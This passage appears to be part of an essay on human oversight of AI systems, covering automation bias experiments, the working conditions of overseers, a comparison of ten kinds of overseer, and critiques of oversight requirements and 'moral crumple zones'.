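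A careful volunteer could block the answer but doesn't know the legal notice period, so she lacks knowledge.

Another lawyer has the knowledge and the authority, but this is her 300th conversation of the day and she reads the number without taking it in. She lacks self-control, which here has little to do with willpower. Sterz and colleagues describe a job watching self-driving vehicles that is so dull any normal person's mind would wander.

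A third lawyer notices the mistake and could block the answer, but she loses her bonus if she blocks too many answers, so her intentions don't fit the role.

The conditions are useful because failing to meet each one needs a different remedy. A course in housing law would help the volunteer but not the lawyer with the useless button. The conditions are less useful for predicting who will oversee AI well, because Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" in a given job.

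### How pay, time and job security affect the conditions

Suppose the charity pays a checker 10 cents an answer and she takes 30 seconds to read each one. One answer in five is wrong, and correcting it takes two more minutes for no extra money. If she corrects every wrong answer, she averages 54 seconds an answer and earns $6.67 an hour, compared with the $12 she could earn by approving everything.

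Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people make fewer corrections when each one takes more effort. They asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions.

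Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, so a small reward may not make up for a badly designed task. The experiment did not compare piece rates with hourly pay, though paying the charity's checker by the hour is the more obvious remedy.

Short deadlines can leave an overseer without the knowledge she needs, because she cannot look anything up in ten seconds. They can also take away her power to block an answer, if the chance to do so passes before she has read it.

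Insecure work mainly affects whether people use the power they have. A checker who fears for her contract, as Sama's annotators did, may have a working stop button and never press it. Sterz and colleagues point out that even a secure employee may hesitate to override the system if she has to write a report each time.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Automation bias is the best-studied failure of oversight. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how quickly people learn to distrust a bad model. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired.

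In the first four conversations, the researchers told the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. Students learned the right answer after every conversation, so they could see how reliable the model was.

| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---:|
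| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

About 40% would have switched by chance, because the student had been unsure about the fifth question. Four wrong answers in a row therefore reduced students' trust without removing it.

In the experiments without feedback, people adopted the answer of a consistently wrong model 48% of the time and that of a consistently right model 38% of the time, which was not a reliable difference.

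These figures probably overstate the danger for a qualified overseer. The model was trying to persuade, and the students had scored 49% on two-option questions, about the same as guessing. The students resemble the volunteer who doesn't know the notice period. Arguing for the true answer made the model more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their own answer, which is a reason to choose overseers who know the subject.

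The results also suggest that overseers need to find out when they were wrong. A checker who approves translations may never hear which ones misled a reader. Her employer could plant known errors among the translations and show her afterwards which ones she missed. This would use hidden test questions, which are common in annotation, to teach her rather than to reject her work.

Studies of experts and trainees show smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists, who did better overall with AI advice than without it. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led to an error that the pathologist would probably not have made alone, which is automation bias in its purest form. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, though there were perhaps too few cases to tell. More often, the pathologists resisted advice that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the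 advice was correct.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice.

Counting how often people change their minds misses cases where an AI system confirms a mistake they have already made. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system's estimate sometimes matched a pathologist's mistaken one, and the agreement reinforced the mistake. An overseer who agrees with a model may therefore become more confident even when both are wrong.

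Oversight can add more errors than it removes if the overseer rejects correct answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong. An overseer corrects 30 but also changes 40 right answers to wrong ones, so 60 wrong answers go out instead of 50. If a better model made only ten mistakes, the same overseer would have fewer errors to catch and about as many correct answers to spoil.

According to Sterz and colleagues, automation bias also becomes more likely as a system becomes more reliable, because it is reasonable to pay less attention to something that rarely fails. Employers should therefore measure both kinds of error when they choose overseers. In the emissions task, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or other demographics did. These results may not hold in a task where most suggestions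 are right and hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

### What oversight is like as a job

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, while an overseer may do the job for years. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) with 12 people who had graded work in computer science or psychology. In four groups of three, the participants checked an AI system's grades for student answers, discussed how it felt, and designed a better interface on paper.

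Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's. They soon found they could not finish, and many felt frustrated or useless. Some turned to the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is a poor way to find serious mistakes.

Some participants looked for students whom the AI had failed by a narrow margin. One of them had a better experience than the rest of the group, because a correction could save a student from failing unfairly. Another participant, who looked for undeserved full marks, felt bad about taking points away. What participants chose to check therefore affected both which errors they could find and how they felt about the work.

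The participants wanted to understand their role, understand the AI, do something meaningful and have contact with other people. Two groups left out a button for accepting each grade, because it encouraged them to regrade everything. Another group made the AI look like a dancing penguin, which might make the work more pleasant but could also make people trust the AI too much. The researchers developed 12 design considerations from the workshops and existing theory about good work. They did not measure how many wrong grades people caught, so the workshops show what overseers want but not whether having it makes them more accurate.

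The statistics tutors in the October 2026 study oversaw AI as part of their real jobs. Faas and colleagues sat in on 12 weekly meetings, held workshops after six and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. In week nine they added six features to the interface, including a page for sharing interesting conversations and a way to message students.

The tutors valued the sharing page, and had already been passing anonymised conversations to each other through private channels. But they still didn't know what they were supposed to correct. One tutor noticed a problem in one chat and saw "the opposite" as the problem in another. If one tutor marks the assistant down for giving away too much and another for helping too little, a developer cannot act on both. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can solve this, because the teaching staff have to decide how the assistant should behave.

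Besides lacking stimulation, the tutors had little power, since their comments rarely changed the assistant, and no agreed standard for judging answers. One said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Their motivation seems to have suffered as a result, which suggests that an employer can damage an overseer's intentions by ignoring her reports.

Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, which made the job more rewarding. But an overseer who learns the subject from a model may also learn its mistakes and so be unable to catch them.

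### Ten candidates

The table shows how possible overseers score on the four conditions. The scores are for typical working conditions, and several would change under a different contract or system.

| Candidate | Power | Knowledge | Self-control | Intentions | Best placed to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Weak | Varies | Weak on piece rates | Mixed | Rude, garbled or plainly irrelevant answers |
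| Hired annotators | Weak | Fair | Depends on quotas | Fair | Faults that recur across many answers |
| Domain experts | Fair | Strong on the subject | Fair | Fair | Convincing but false claims |
| Trained oversight staff | Strong if authorised | Strong on the system | Fair | Strong | Malfunctions and unusual behaviour |
| End users | Strong over their own use | Strong on their own case | Fair | Strong for themselves | Answers that don't fit their circumstances |
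| Affected communities | Weak | Strong on effects | Limited by spare time | Strong | Unfair patterns and harm to non-users |
| Workers' representatives | Weak to fair | Strong on conditions | Fair | Strong for members | Quotas that make checking impossible |
| Developers | Strong | Strong on the model | Fair | Mixed | Causes of errors in the model |
| Auditors and regulators | Strong, but often late | Depends on access | Fair | Strong if independent | Failures a company overlooks or hides |
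| Other AI systems | Whatever people allow | Fair | Don't tire | Uncertain | Known kinds of error in large volumes |

Crowdworkers often know things that better-paid overseers don't, such as a dialect that a filter wrongly marks as offensive. But a crowdworker usually sees one item at a time and can only submit a label. Hired annotators see enough output to notice patterns, such as a chatbot that keeps inventing sources, but their managers determine whether anybody hears about them.

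Domain experts and trained oversight staff have complementary strengths. A housing lawyer knows the notice period, while someone trained to oversee a chatbot may know that it tends to confuse English and Scottish law. However, experts' other duties can conflict with oversight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruitment manager who has to invite the best candidates while checking whether the software's ranking is fair. If correcting an unfair ranking means inviting people who look weaker on paper, she cannot fully meet both duties.

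**End users** can judge whether an answer fits their situation. A tenant may see that a chatbot has wrongly assumed she has a written lease. But she is asking because she doesn't know the law, so she is poorly placed to tell if the chatbot gives the wrong notice period.

**Affected communities** include people who never use the system. A rejected job applicant sees only her own rejection, but a group that collects 500 cases might find that the software rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men. The group would need the company's records to prove it, and someone with authority would have to act on the findings.

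**Workers' representatives** can raise problems that an individual checker would risk her job by mentioning. Turkopticon's organisers, for example, raised the problem of mass rejections of work on MTurk. Representatives may be the first to learn that checkers have only 15 seconds to read a medical answer, though they are not obviously qualified to judge whether the answer is correct.

Developers have the most power to fix a fault, but they also gain from releasing the product on time. Auditors and regulators can compare a company's promises with its records, for example by checking whether the named overseer ever overrides anything. But they usually get involved after the harm has begun, and can do little without access to those records.

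**Other AI systems** can read everything, but a checking model may share the mistakes of the model it checks. They are best suited to assisting a human overseer. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a model offers a set of answers that very probably contains the right one. The system uses the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, this makes decisions more accurate.

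No candidate is strong on all four conditions. For decisions with serious consequences, the best single choice is probably a domain expert with training in the AI system, paid time for checking, a secure job and the authority to stop the system. Few annotators have all of these, but an employer could give its current annotators the last three.

### When a requirement for oversight makes matters worse

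Oversight can also do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having somebody approve each decision. Others rely on officials' discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

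Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies assume. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. One exception is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff using a child-welfare tool overrode many of its errors.

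If people can't catch the errors, a promise of oversight mostly makes the public less worried about them. Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's prediction of whether a defendant would be arrested again. The court worried about mistakes and bias but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is pointless unless it can change a sentence, in which case the court's worries about mistakes and bias return.

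How much harm the promise of human oversight does depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose staff at a benefits office make 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. The office switches to software that makes 900, and overseers correct 300 of them, leaving 600. The overseers have reduced the software's mistakes, but if the office would not have bought the software without that promise, claimants are worse off, with 100 more mistakes than before.

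Green's evidence is strongest for predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested next year, which a judge can't check at the time. His conclusion that people generally oversee AI badly is less secure for factual text that the overseer has the knowledge and time to check, such as a notice period that a lawyer can look up in a minute.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the reputation of those who built it.

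In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, working from misleading information, made the serious mistake of shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the cooling-water level, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down and may have been watching her phone. When Elish wrote about the crash, the driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

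Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly. The technicians had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks people are more likely to blame the operator straight after a highly publicised accident. She uses a few cases to explain how this happens, but they are too few to show how often it does.

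A low-paid checker could be in a similar position with much less publicity. Suppose a hired annotator checks 800 replies from a medical chatbot in an eight-hour shift, or one every 36 seconds. Eight replies per shift are dangerous, and she catches 95% of them, which is a very good rate. She still misses about two dangerous replies in a five-day week, and the system records her worker number beside each one.

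If a patient is harmed, the company can truthfully say that a person approved the reply. The annotator did miss something, but she didn't choose the model, the quota or the 36 seconds. Her employer might let her contract run out, and she may never see the records she would need to defend herself, as the moderators found when they requested their files from Sama and Teleperformance.

### Does a well-designed role avoid unfair blame?

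Defenders of oversight can reply that the annotator's bad job is no argument against good ones. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible only if she has power, knowledge and self-control. If the annotator had ten minutes for each reply, medical training and a working stop button, it would be fair to blame her for carelessly approving a lethal dose.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how the number of options an overseer has affects her sense of responsibility. In a simulation, 274 people watched a delivery drone get into difficulty ten times. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one. An AI system had greyed out any actions it judged unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject all the actions, but did so less than 2% of the time.

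People with one option felt less responsible for a crash than people with two or more. This fits the reply, since people seem to notice when they have no meaningful choice. But those with one option did not hold the drone's developer more responsible, which suggests that unfair blame could go unchallenged, because an overseer who feels powerless may not conclude that the developer was at fault.

The experiment's tenth flight is more troubling for the reply. Every action on that flight led to a crash, yet participants with two, four or six options rated themselves as more responsible afterwards. They may have been thinking of earlier crashes too. Still, the result suggests that a company could make overseers feel responsible by offering them choices that make no difference. Faas, Uth and colleagues warn designers against this.

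Giving overseers a choice did not make the drone safer either. Only the group with a single option made significantly better decisions, because the AI system had already chosen for them. In that setting, the designer could not get the safest result and also give the overseer a real decision. The drone and the crashes were not real, and few participants would have had experience of such work, so trained overseers might have done better.

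A well-designed oversight role can therefore make blame fairer, but employers have reasons to create one that only looks well designed. Job design also cannot make an unjust use of AI acceptable, as Green argues about facial recognition. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, two of whom were disciplined. The chief had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators might have prevented the arrest by being more careful, but they had not chosen to use the system.

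As a safeguard, before punishing an overseer, an employer could be required to prove that the conditions for good oversight were in place. For the medical checker, it would have to show how long she had for each reply, what training she received and what happened when she raised earlier problems. A company that allows 36 seconds per reply would have difficulty proving that those conditions were met.

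### One overseer or several

A second overseer helps only if she catches errors the first one misses. If two people each catch 70 of 100 errors independently, together they catch about 91. If both overlook the same 30 because the model's explanation sounds convincing, the second adds nothing. Each may also read less carefully because she expects the other to notice mistakes.

Dividing the work by type of error is more promising than having everyone check the same thing. The housing charity could let tenants report answers that don't fit their case, have annotators look for recurring faults, and send legal questions to a lawyer. The charity would still need to name one person who can switch the chatbot off, or each group might assume another was handling the problem. Sterz and colleagues allow for shared responsibility, so the charity's managers would still be responsible for risks they knew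 about and could have reduced.

Green's proposal for institutional oversight would place the main decision before a system is used. A government agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, which must be approved before the agency can use the system. Some uses would be banned no matter how accurate the system or how careful the overseer.

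This puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, so it is a better answer to the moral crumple zone than a redesigned screen. But it is slow, and well-organised groups could dominate the public review. Green designed it for governments, and a private company would have little reason to submit to it unless required by law. Even an approved chatbot would still make mistakes every day that somebody has to catch.

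The two approaches work best together, with the institution testing its overseers before it relies on them. The housing charity could mix 100 wrong answers into 1,000 and have its checkers review them at the pace and pay it plans to use. If they missed 60, the charity would know before any tenant lost her home that it needed different checkers, more time for each answer, or no chatbot.
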